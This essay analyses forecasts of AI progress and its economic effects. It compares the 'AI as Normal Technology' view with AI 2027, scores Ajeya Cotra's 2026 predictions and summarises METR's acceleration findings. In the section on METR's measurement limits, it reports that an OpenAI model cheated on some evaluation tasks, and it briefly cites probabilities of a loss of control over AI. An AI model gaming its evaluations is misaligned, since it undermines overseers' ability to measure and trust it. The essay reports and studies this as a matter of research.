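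*AI as Normal Technology* counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still have major effects. The paper's claim is that people will adopt AI about as fast as they adopted earlier general-purpose technologies, and that they can stay in control of it. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan told Mounk that the effects would come over "decades, not months or years". Mounk objected that something on the scale of electricity still sounds rather abnormal, even if the change takes decades. The timescale is the part of the claim that proponents of fast progress reject.

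### Four stages with separate speeds

Kapoor and Narayanan divide the path from a discovery to its effects into four stages. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's talk *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Language models | Computing power, cost, and researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Development of products | An AI code editor | Costly mistakes, and knowledge that organisations never write down |
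| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | The time users need to change their habits and learn the risks |
| Adaptation | Highly personalised software | Changes to firms, laws and professional norms |

Product development depends on experience from real use, which can be slow to gather. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned superhuman chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of trial and correction, but this took more than two decades because, for safety, each round of road tests could be only somewhat larger than the last.

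Kapoor and Narayanan call the distance between what AI can do and what it does dependably the capability-reliability gap. One of their examples is an agent that books flights and has to call a language model dozens of times. If each call goes wrong 2% of the time, independently of the others, an agent that makes 36 calls completes

$$0.98^{36} \approx 48\%$$

of its bookings. To fail on only one booking in a hundred, it would need an error rate of about 0.03% per call, some 70 times lower. The sum is too pessimistic for an agent that notices its mistakes and corrects them, but it shows how a model that nearly always gets each step right can still be a poor travel agent.

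In medicine and law the delays are longer. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a sepsis prediction tool that had looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected what doctors already knew. Kapoor and Narayanan also looked at about 50 kinds of software that predict how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

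"AI as Normal Technology" uses the electric motor as its main precedent for slow adaptation. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity had little measurable effect on productivity. Factory owners who just replaced steam with electricity gained little. The gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around the production line, which also required different managers, workers and training.

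*Lab vs. Life* (2025), a Second Thoughts post that Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed in draft, gives two replies that a proponent might make. AI might adapt itself to an existing job, so that firms would not have to reorganise around it, and new companies that use AI heavily might take customers from older ones that hesitate. The first reply seems right for some office work, since an agent can use the same programs as an employee. Programming also shows that adoption can be quick. By January 2026, AI wrote nearly all of Anthropic's code, according to the head of its coding product. But unlike a hospital, Anthropic builds the technology, has staff who know it better than almost anyone, and needs no regulator's approval to change its code.

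### Which of the predictions can fail

Kapoor and Narayanan described their account as the median outcome and chose not to quantify probabilities, but they tried to make predictions that could show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. The table lists the main predictions and one they added in November 2025.

| Prediction | What would count against it | How testable it is |
|---|---|---|
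| AI will spread slowly in tasks where mistakes have serious consequences | Hospitals or courts handing such decisions to AI within a few years | Fairly, once someone names the tasks and defines "slowly" |
| AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events | AI clearly beating a strong human team on the same questions | Well, if the rules say what help the people may use |
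| AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests | An experiment in which AI does so | Poorly, since a realistic experiment would harm its subjects |
| A growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI | Companies automating whole departments and leaving nobody in charge | Poorly, because "control" can include telling the AI what to do |
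| For at least 50 years, there will be many jobs that people do better than the best AI | AI that outperforms people at nearly every job | It could fail in any year, but nobody can confirm it before 2075 |

The forecasting prediction is the best of these. It follows from Kapoor and Narayanan's theory that chance plays such a large part in elections and wars that skilled people already forecast them about as well as possible. More computation helps enormously in chess, but they think it would add little here. According to the Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, AI forecasters have come close to the accuracy of the best humans, and the next year or two should show whether they level off at or slightly above that accuracy, as the theory predicts, or go far beyond it.

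The rules first need to bar the human team from using AI like the one it is competing against, because otherwise the prediction cannot fail. Kapoor and Narayanan let the team use "simple automated tools", and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) adds that advances in AI can improve the human side as well. A team that may consult the competing AI can copy its answer, so it need never do worse.

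Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction about persuasion is also hard to test. They give little weight to experiments in which people only say whether they believe a claim, or give up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. By Kapoor and Narayanan's standard, even this large advantage does not refute the prediction.

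The guide also changed how much the whole thesis claims. Kapoor and Narayanan called it "almost tautological" for readers who share their assumptions, and "a very weak claim". OpenAI's GPT-5 had just disappointed many people, and some of them became more sympathetic to the essay. Kapoor and Narayanan said this was a mistake, because their reasons for expecting slow effects did not depend on AI progress stalling. Neither a weak model nor a breakthrough the next day would be evidence for or against those reasons.

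This position is consistent, and more honest than claiming every disappointing product as support. It also means that almost all the evidence about benchmarks, time horizons and mathematical proofs is about equally likely whether or not Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is true (a likelihood ratio of about 1 to 1). They allowed one exception, which is that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, and in that case they would probably be wrong about nearly everything at once.

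### What both sides signed

In July 2025, researchers from both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, but found none. Asterisk published the resulting article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, that November. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote it with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027*, and with Nicholas Carlini, who had brought the group together.

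Much of it turns on what they call strong AGI, meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything people can do faster and more cheaply. Both sides agreed that:

- Until strong AGI exists, AI is a normal technology. When it takes over a task, people move to others, and industries hand over work gradually.
- AI may match or beat human experts on all the main existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028.
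- At the end of 2029, AI might still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably on an ordinary website.
- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. Early that year the world will probably look basically as it did in 2025, with people employed to do most things and AI unable to discover new science independently.

The *AI 2027* group expected AI companies to reach strong AGI by automating their own research, which would speed up progress dramatically. Kapoor and Narayanan thought nobody could build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from the outside world and could learn only as fast as that world allowed. The median forecasts of Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

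Kapoor and Narayanan give their clearest condition for failure in this article. If someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, by about the end of 2035, their view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". All three of the others put the chance of strong AGI by then at roughly 50% or more. If a company built strong AGI but didn't release it, or a government forbade its use, each side could claim to have been right, because strong AGI would exist without being deployed.

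The article predicted that the two views would diverge only after 2029. Thirteen months on, that already looks too late. The sentence about new science now looks the least accurate, because AI settled the Navier–Stokes problem only ten months after the article appeared. Someone could object that mathematics is not science, or that people chose the problem, but neither side seems to have expected anything like it before 2029.

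The *AI 2027* group has also changed its dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so they presumably no longer expect early 2029 to look like 2025. Kapoor and Narayanan have not announced a similar change, so the two groups' forecasts for 2027 and 2028 should now differ.

### Responsible scepticism

Williams, whose November 2026 essay cited the superforecasters' poor record on the Mathematical Olympiad, is himself a sceptic. He describes what he calls the superintelligence perspective as three claims about the next few years: AI will automate the work of improving AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and those systems will transform the world soon after they arrive. He favours "responsible AI scepticism" and names Narayanan among those who practise it.

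A responsible sceptic, in Williams's sense, accepts that AI is improving fast, and does not call language models fancy autocomplete, predict that deep learning is about to stall, or assume that human abilities rest on something no machine could copy. But the sceptic thinks self-improvement may be slower than proponents expect, superintelligence patchier and less powerful, and the transformation more gradual.

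The general argument for gradual effects is that proponents predict the largest and fastest change in human history, and changes like that almost never happen, so anyone should start out doubtful. Narayanan and Kapoor's four stages add specific reasons to expect delay. Williams grants that none of these arguments is decisive. He writes that at most they show that proponents are wrong about the speed and scale of change, and that the strongest arguments give no reason to doubt its direction.

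Rapid transformations are rare, so it is reasonable to start out doubtful that one is coming, but how doubtful to remain depends on the evidence. A sceptic who cites only their rarity leaves that evidence out. Suppose someone gives a 2% chance to a transformation within a few years, then sees evidence that is ten times as likely if the transformation is coming as if it is not. Their estimate should rise to about 17%, which is still unlikely but deserves to be taken far more seriously.

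The concession about direction leaves a wide range of futures open. Some proponents expect a century of technological progress in a decade. If it took 30 years instead, change would be slower and more gradual than they predicted, but still more than three times as fast as in the previous century. The same would be true of the prediction if AI turned out to matter only about as much as the smartphone. Williams's position covers both cases, so at present it could be shown wrong only if everything the superintelligence perspective predicts came true.

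One way to make the claim of gradual effects definite is to forecast economic growth. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3% a year, and at 3% an economy doubles in about 23 years. A sceptic could, for example, give a 90% chance that world output will not double in less than ten years at any time before 2045. Doubling in ten years takes growth of 7.2% a year, so the forecast would fail if growth were as fast as proponents describe, but not if there were merely a strong boom.

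Kapoor and Narayanan's claim is about a delay, so a second kind of number suits it better. They could forecast how many years will pass between AI doing the work of an occupation, such as insurance claims handling, reliably in trials and AI doing half of that work in practice. If they said at least ten years and a proponent said three, events could settle the disagreement, regardless of when the trials succeed.

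### Khoja and Ren's probabilities

On the other side of the dispute, Adam Khoja and Richard Ren published *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* at the end of 2025 (Ren and Khoja, 2025). It gives probabilities for more than 30 events and, for many of them, specifies what would count as the event happening. The table shows some of the questions about the pace of AI or its effects.

| Event | Their probability | State in early December 2026 |
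|---|---|---|
| By March 2027, AI does software tasks that take people eight hours, with 50% success | 90% | Happened |
| By the end of November 2026, AI meaningfully outperforms most trained people at forecasting geopolitical events | 60% | Probably happened |
| By the end of 2027, an AI remote worker can complete projects alone that take a person weeks | 65% | Open |
| By 2040, at least four of the seven Millennium Prize problems are solved | 70% | Open, with three solved |
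| By the end of 2035, AI alone runs a company worth $100 billion | 75% | Open |
| By the end of 2035, manufacturers have made more than a billion general-purpose robots | 60% | Open |
| World output doubles within four years, before the end of 2040 | 75% | Open |

Measured by METR's suite, the answer to the software question became yes more than a year's worth of progress ahead of its deadline. Claude Opus 4.6 had probably passed eight hours by February, and GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week removed the doubt. The Millennium question is also much closer to a yes, since three of the seven problems are now solved and one more proof in 13 years would be enough.

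Khoja and Ren wrote their forecasting question to test a prediction by Kapoor and Narayanan. They interpreted it as saying that AI would not outperform trained people at forecasting for at least a decade, although *AI as Normal Technology* sets no date. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on Metaculus questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in spring 2025.

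Bots that tie with professionals are presumably better than most trained people, so the question should probably resolve as yes. Not everyone will accept that. *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, from Good Judgment, points out that Metaculus's professionals are not Good Judgment's Superforecasters, who must answer at least 100 questions to be considered for certification. Good Judgment has invited the leading AI companies to a proper contest, but none has accepted so far. It sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the result, but a contest would still be a good way to test the claim.

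Khoja and Ren's 60% forecast gets a log-score penalty of 0.51 nats if the answer is yes and 0.92 if it is no. Neither answer would yet count against Kapoor and Narayanan, who predicted that bots would tie with teams of trained people using simple tools. But the humans' 20-point lead vanished in little more than a year, which doesn't look like a plateau, and another year on the same trend would put the bots well ahead.

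Most of the events on Khoja and Ren's list concern what AI will be able to do, and all of those could happen on time without contradicting the claim that effects take decades. But the list also includes a doubling of world output in four years, which would not be gradual. It requires growth of almost 19% a year, more than six times the rate of the Industrial Revolution. Khoja and Ren gave it a 75% probability. Kapoor and Narayanan have not given a probability, though anything above a few per cent would be hard to reconcile with their essay. The drawback of this test is that its deadline is 14 years away.

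### The economy in 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan reported in May 2026 that Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepted their account of the labour market. His reasons were that growth was still average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in occupations that had seemed easy to automate. He disagreed with them about dangers such as cyberattacks, because AI can create new risks that even its developers do not know about.

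The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3%. That increase came from spending on AI, and would have appeared even if nobody had found a use for what was built. Furman called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

The productivity gains one would expect from AI so far are small enough to be hard to detect. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The survey researchers estimated a gain in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, a quarter of the share of hours. By the end of 2025, the share of working hours was about 5.7%, according to the figure Todd used to grade his forecasts. If the same ratio holds, AI had by then made American workers about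 1.4% more productive. Over the three years since ChatGPT appeared, that is less than half a percentage point a year, and productivity growth normally varies by more than that from year to year.

Young workers are the likeliest group to show an early effect, because a firm that needs fewer people can stop hiring beginners long before it dismisses anyone. The findings conflict:

- In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, found employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI 19% below that of their peers.
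- In France, the Banque de France (2026), in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but saw no fall in the total number of employees.
- In Canada, the national statistics office found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

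A 19% gap is large for the workers affected, and it appeared within four years of ChatGPT's release, which is quick compared with the effects of electricity. The Canadian result is a reason to be cautious about what caused the gap. Neither finding shows up in overall unemployment, because young people in the most exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce.

Usage figures look much more dramatic, but Kapoor and Narayanan distrust them. In the guide, they distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how long people use it and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. In a 2024 American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from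 11% the year before. So OpenAI's count of 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026 shows that access has spread faster than for any earlier general-purpose technology, but it doesn't show how much users' work has changed.

The share of working hours in which people use AI is a better measure, and it does not clearly favour either side. If it grew by about 40% in 2025 and keeps growing at that rate, it will reach half of all working hours in 2032. That is much too slow to fit *AI 2027*, but much faster than the 40 years that electricity took. The measure includes hours in which someone only consults a chatbot, which is very different from AI taking over the work.

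Revenue has grown fastest of all. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue was $100 billion a year by July 2026. That is still less than a thousandth of world output, but if it tripled every year, it would equal a tenth of today's world output in a little over four years. Revenue is also harder to dismiss than a count of users, because customers' willingness to pay is evidence that they get something useful from AI.

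### Whether little disruption favours the gradual view

Proponents predicted that AI would improve very fast and that it would transform the world. The first prediction has come true. Some commentators firmly conclude from this record that greater ability does not quickly lead to disruption, because if it did, AI as capable as today's would have disrupted the economy more than it has.

Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025, and Dario Amodei warned that year of an imminent white-collar "bloodbath". An unemployment rate below 5% counts against forecasts like these, at least where their dates have passed.

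The calm economy of 2026 is much weaker evidence against *AI 2027*. The *AI 2027* team had signed a statement that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that people would still be doing most jobs in early 2029. If the team would have given a 90% chance to an economy this calm, and Kapoor and Narayanan 98%, the calm favours the gradual view by 1.09 to 1. Four more such years would be stronger evidence, but some of it would be evidence that AI had improved more slowly than expected, which is a separate question from whether its effects are gradual.

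The delay can't be properly tested until very capable AI exists. Suppose a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and Kokotajlo now expect, and companies are free to use what it produces. If output per worker were still growing at 2% a year in 2032, Kapoor and Narayanan would have been right about the delay, which most proponents would have badly misjudged. If no such AI arrives, 2% growth in 2032 will be almost no evidence of how long its effects would have taken.

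## One forecaster's probability ranges for 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan chose not to put probabilities on their account. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report forecast transformative AI from trends in computing power, has published numerical predictions for both 2025 and 2026. She posted the 2026 predictions on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, on 14 January 2026, along with her own grading of the 2025 ones.

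### Errors in both directions in 2025

In December 2024, Cotra forecast benchmark scores for the end of 2025 in a survey by the forecasting group Sage. A year later, she found that her forecasts had been too high on almost every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where the best score jumped from about 2% to about 24% a week after she answered the survey, when OpenAI announced o3.

She expected the AI companies' combined annualized revenue to grow from $4.5 billion to about $17 billion, but it reached $30.5 billion. She overestimated benchmark progress and underestimated real-world usefulness, which is the opposite of what people often say forecasters do.

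Part of the revenue error may have come from the survey. A friend of Cotra's who looked into it thought that revenue at the end of 2024 had been about $6.4 billion, not $4.5 billion. Her forecast assumed growth of about 3.8 times, which would have given $24 billion from the higher starting point, so the starting figure could account for about half of the miss.

If she had corrected for these results mechanically, she would have lowered her benchmark forecasts for 2026 and raised her revenue forecast. Lower benchmark forecasts would have been a mistake, as the latest values show:

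| Measure | January 2026 | 20th percentile | Median | 80th percentile | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% time horizon that METR has reported | About 5 hours | 15 hours | 24 hours | About 40 hours | About 40 hours, on an enlarged suite |
| Highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | 154 | Not given | 169 | Not given | 174 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $60 billion | $110 billion | $300 billion | $100 billion in July, without xAI |

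### From a doubling time to a forecast

To turn a view about speed into a number, a forecaster needs a starting value $h_0$, a doubling time $d$ and a period $t$:

$$h(t) = h_0 \cdot 2^{\,t/d}$$

Cotra started from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% time horizon of about five hours. In her March review of the forecast, she calculated the time horizon that three trends would have implied after a year. The last column covers the period from Opus 4.5's release on 24 November 2025 to the end of 2026.

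| Period behind the trend | Doubling time | After one year | From release to the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours | 19 hours |
| 2024 and 2025 | 118 days | 43 hours | 53 hours |
| 2025 alone | 3.5 months | 54 hours | 68 hours |

She relied mostly on the long-run trend, which she remembered as two doublings a year. That gave 20 hours, which she raised to 24 because growth might have sped up. She took the 118-day trend seriously but didn't work out what it implied, and she hardly considered the 3.5-month figure.

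A forecaster might prefer a long trend because seven years of data are less noisy than one, and because a short burst of growth may end. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason to distrust part of the recent speed-up. For an AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take them two minutes, but difficulty rises steadily on longer tasks. Raising an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

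According to Lee's figures for Understanding AI, GPT-4 had a horizon of four minutes in March 2023, and o1 had a horizon of 40 minutes in December 2024. So some of the rapid growth in 2024 may have come from crossing the easy stretch. But this is no reason to discount the growth in 2025, when the horizon rose from 40 minutes to about five hours.

The formula can also convert her forecasts into doubling times. Starting from five hours, her 20th percentile of 15 hours implies a doubling time of about 230 days over the year, her median 161 days, and her 80th percentile 122 days. Her middle 60% therefore ran from slightly slower than the seven-year average to about as fast as 2024 and 2025 together. The pace of 2025 alone was faster than that range, so she gave less than a 20% chance to that pace continuing for another year. She might have noticed this if she had done the calculation in January.

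### The revision in March

In February METR estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, then corrected a mistake in its analysis and lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. The model came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. On 5 March Cotra, who by then worked at METR, wrote that her forecasts for software already felt "much too conservative".

The forecast had not failed yet, since it was for December and 12 hours was still below her 20th percentile. But nearly eleven months of progress remained between the model's release and the end of the year. Even with a doubling time of 212 days, 12 hours would grow to about 35, well above her median, and with a doubling time of 3.5 months it would grow to about 100. She now guessed the horizon would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

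The measurement was weak evidence for such a large change. Its confidence interval was wide, and if the true value was at the bottom, 5.3 hours, the long-run trend would give about 15 hours in December, which was her original 20th percentile. Lee argued in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally either. She gave more weight to the model's successes on tasks longer than eight hours, four of which it completed in all six attempts, and to the very large programs that agents had written. These suggested that by December agents would fail fewer than half of all 24-hour tasks.

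Because Cotra had used numbers, she could check the starting value, the doubling time and the period separately, and she found mistakes in two of them. She had counted growth only from January, which left out more than a month of it, and had given too much weight to the long-run trend. She concluded that she should have used the previous year to forecast the next, instead of the previous seven.

The results since then mostly support this lesson. METR's figure of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra, published within a year of Opus 4.5's release, is eight times the starting value, which means it doubled every four months or faster on average. The comparison is loose because METR changed its tasks in between. A rule based on one year of growth would also have projected a temporary burst as if it would continue.

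### Scoring a percentile

A forecast of a quantity needs a different scoring rule from a forecast of a yes-or-no event. The usual one is the quantile loss, or pinball loss. If a forecaster gives the value $q$ as the percentile $\tau$ (0.5 for the median, 0.8 for the 80th), and the outcome is $y$, the penalty is

$$L_\tau(q,y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

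For a median, the penalty is half the distance to the outcome. For an 80th percentile, the penalty is 0.8 for each unit the outcome is above the forecast and 0.2 for each unit it is below. A forecaster who sets this percentile too low in order to look precise therefore gets a large penalty whenever the outcome is higher. The expected penalty is smallest when the forecaster chooses the $q$ that they think the outcome has an 80% chance of falling below, so the rule is proper.

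Cotra's ECI forecast is the easiest to score. The index had been growing by 15.5 points a year, and she extended that trend from 154 to 169. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, so the penalty for her median is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 points if no model scores higher before the year ends. At the growth rate she assumed, five points is about four months of progress. Some of the miss is again because she started her extrapolation too late. Gemini 3 Pro, the model that scored 154, came out in November 2025, and extrapolating from then gives 171.

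A change in the scale may explain more of it. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put GPT-6 Astra at 166, while Epoch AI's November newsletter put it at 169. Epoch estimates all the scores together, so new results can move old ones, and the index grew from 37 benchmarks in January to 59 by September. If the top of the scale rose by three points for this reason, Fable 5.2 would have scored 171 on the earlier scale and the penalty would be one point. Cotra gave no 20th or 80th percentile for the ECI, so we can't tell whether an error of five points should have surprised her.

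The revenue forecast can't be scored until December's figures are available, because Cotra's definition multiplies that month's revenue by 12. OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion by July, so the final figure will probably be above her median. Suppose it is $130 billion. The penalty would then be 10 for her median of $110 billion, 14 for her 20th percentile of $60 billion, and 34 for her 80th percentile of $300 billion. The outcome would be within her range, but the rule still penalizes the range's width.

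She also made a mistake in her revenue median, which she described as a roughly fivefold increase, matching her best guess for 2025. But $110 billion is only 3.6 times $30.5 billion. A fivefold increase would have been about $150 billion.

The time horizon is harder to score. Cotra forecast the longest horizon that METR would have reported by the end of the year, and she expected METR to need new tasks, so the 40 hours on the enlarged suite is a fair outcome to use. The penalty is then 8 hours for her median, 5 for her 20th percentile and zero for her 80th. But METR has only estimated how long most of the long tasks take humans. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in those estimates as large as the usual difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 40 hours anywhere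 from 17 to 92.

| Forecast used as a median | Penalty if the true value is 17 hours | If 40 hours | If 92 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (long-run trend) | 0.5 | 12 | 38 |
| 24 hours (Cotra in January) | 3.5 | 8 | 34 |
| 43 hours (118-day trend) | 13 | 1.5 | 24.5 |
| 54 hours (trend of 2025) | 18.5 | 7 | 19 |
| 100 hours (Cotra in March) | 41.5 | 30 | 4 |

If 40 hours is right, the forecast that Cotra abandoned as much too conservative was closer than the revised one, though the revised forecast would be much closer at 92 hours. The revised forecast was also about the tasks in the older suite. The November update added more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America, and this may have lowered the result. METR could still report a longer horizon before the end of December, since the two models that now lead the ECI are newer than GPT-6 Astra.

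In the same reanalysis, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A forecast of the doubling time during 2026 would therefore have been easier to grade than a forecast of the horizon at the end of the year.

### When the measure can no longer keep up

Cotra recognized in January that METR might be unable to measure the outcome. Her 80th percentile was a horizon too long for METR to bound in practice, though "probably around 40 hours" in reality. In May, METR put the limit of reliable measurement at 16 hours, below even her median. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer.

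In June, METR could not give a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol either, this time because the model had cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, about 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as success. Cotra's median was twice the lowest of these figures and less than a tenth of the highest.

One way to settle such a forecast is to record only what the measurement supports, for example that the horizon is above 16 hours. The logarithmic score can still be computed from the probability a forecaster gave to that range. A smooth curve through Cotra's percentiles puts that probability at about 76%. Someone whose median was 100 hours might have given 95%. The likelihood ratio is then 1.25 to 1, so the outcome hardly distinguishes two forecasts whose medians differ by a factor of four.

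If organisers cancel only the questions whose tests models have outgrown, the remaining record will make forecasters who expected slow progress look better than they are. Models outgrow tests when progress is fast, so those are the questions on which these forecasters did worst.

A third option is to name a second measure in advance, such as the ECI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* mentions a rule of thumb that five ECI points go with one doubling of the 80% horizon. That rule would turn this year's 20-point rise into four doublings, from 5 hours to 80. But Naam argues in the same essay that horizons inferred from the ECI greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. The ECI might be a reasonable substitute if the forecast is about benchmarks, but a poor one if it is about work, so the forecaster has to decide which beforehand.

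Harder tasks would not solve every problem, because the time horizon may stop measuring difficulty once tasks are long enough. Cotra gives the example of counting how often *Anna Karenina* mentions a horse. The count might take one person ten hours, but 300 people with a page each could do it in a minute. METR avoids such tasks, but most month-long software projects can also be split up to some extent, and projects that take years nearly always can.

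If projects could be split perfectly, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some copies dividing up the work and others doing it. Its time horizon would then rise sharply without a matching rise in ability. Cotra doubted that splitting would work fully, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. Her colleague Tom Cunningham suggested measuring how long a large team would need instead. The two measures had given similar results on METR's tasks up to about 20 hours.

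### Ten tasks and some extreme possibilities

Cotra also made ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026. She chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, and gave AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier one and a 20% chance of managing the harder one. AI could fail the easier task if progress is slower than she expected, or manage the harder one if it is faster. In August, Planned Obsolescence (2026) published her assessment of how the predictions were doing.

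| Area | Easier task, about 80% | August 2026 | Harder task, about 20% | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player's win rate in *Slay the Spire 2* | Not met |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Not met, but on track | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not met |
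| Game design | Make a visual novel as good as the worst that sell | Probably met | Make a text game or visual novel as good as her favourites | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Met | Write a paper fit for a top journal, from scratch | Disputed |

In June, Claude Fable finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours of play, and in July several AI systems got perfect scores at the Mathematical Olympiad. AI had by then settled more than a dozen open questions, and Cotra was ready to count the harder mathematics task as met. Others objected that AI could not explain its results well enough to write the paper. She decided that the task had been met "in spirit", since she had mainly been thinking of the mathematics. The later proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem strengthen the case on the mathematics but do not show whether AI could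 write the paper.

She judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The table supports this more for mathematics than for logistics, where nobody had shown her an AI that could plan even the birthday party. She thought an AI-planned wedding would be so marketable that she would have heard of one. She had two AI models, Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, do much of the checking, and their results for the party differed. For video, she admitted that she had set the two thresholds too close together.

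Ten tasks are too few to test her probabilities. Someone whose 80% forecasts are perfectly calibrated will still get three or fewer right out of five about 26% of the time. The record is more useful for showing where AI moved faster or slower than she expected.

For the most extreme outcomes, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would nearly fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. She defined this as the point where the leading company could fire its entire technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. She gave 5% to AI that outperforms the world's best expert in every field, 2.5% to AI that could survive and multiply without people, and 0.5% to a permanent loss of control over AI. She wrote that most likely "nothing too crazy" would happen that year.

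The first of these looks very unlikely in the weeks that remain. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's staff. If the company could do without its staff, the answer should be close to 100%. If the year ends without full automation, that result will favor a forecaster who had given it a 1% chance over Cotra by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 to 1.

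In August she had declined to raise her probabilities for these outcomes just because the smaller milestones were coming early. She had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI. Mother Jones reported that by November, after METR's report on Anthropic, she was far more alarmed but thought the debate urgently needed more and better concrete evidence.

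## Has progress sped up? METR's 2026 findings and their critics

Forecasts of AI progress start from an estimate of how fast AI is improving now, and in November 2026 people disagreed even about that. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably because AI was helping to build them. In the same month Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI could reliably do only tasks that take a person about 15 minutes, and that this length was growing slowly.

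### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, and records linking improvements to particular staff. They also interviewed about 15 people, according to passages of the report that Mowshowitz quotes. Three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains.

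The main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range is wider, from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and covers only well-specified tasks.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and progress without AI would run at about 1.2 times the old rate. AI would then make progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be, close to the AI Futures Project's estimate of 1.7. METR thought other causes had played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

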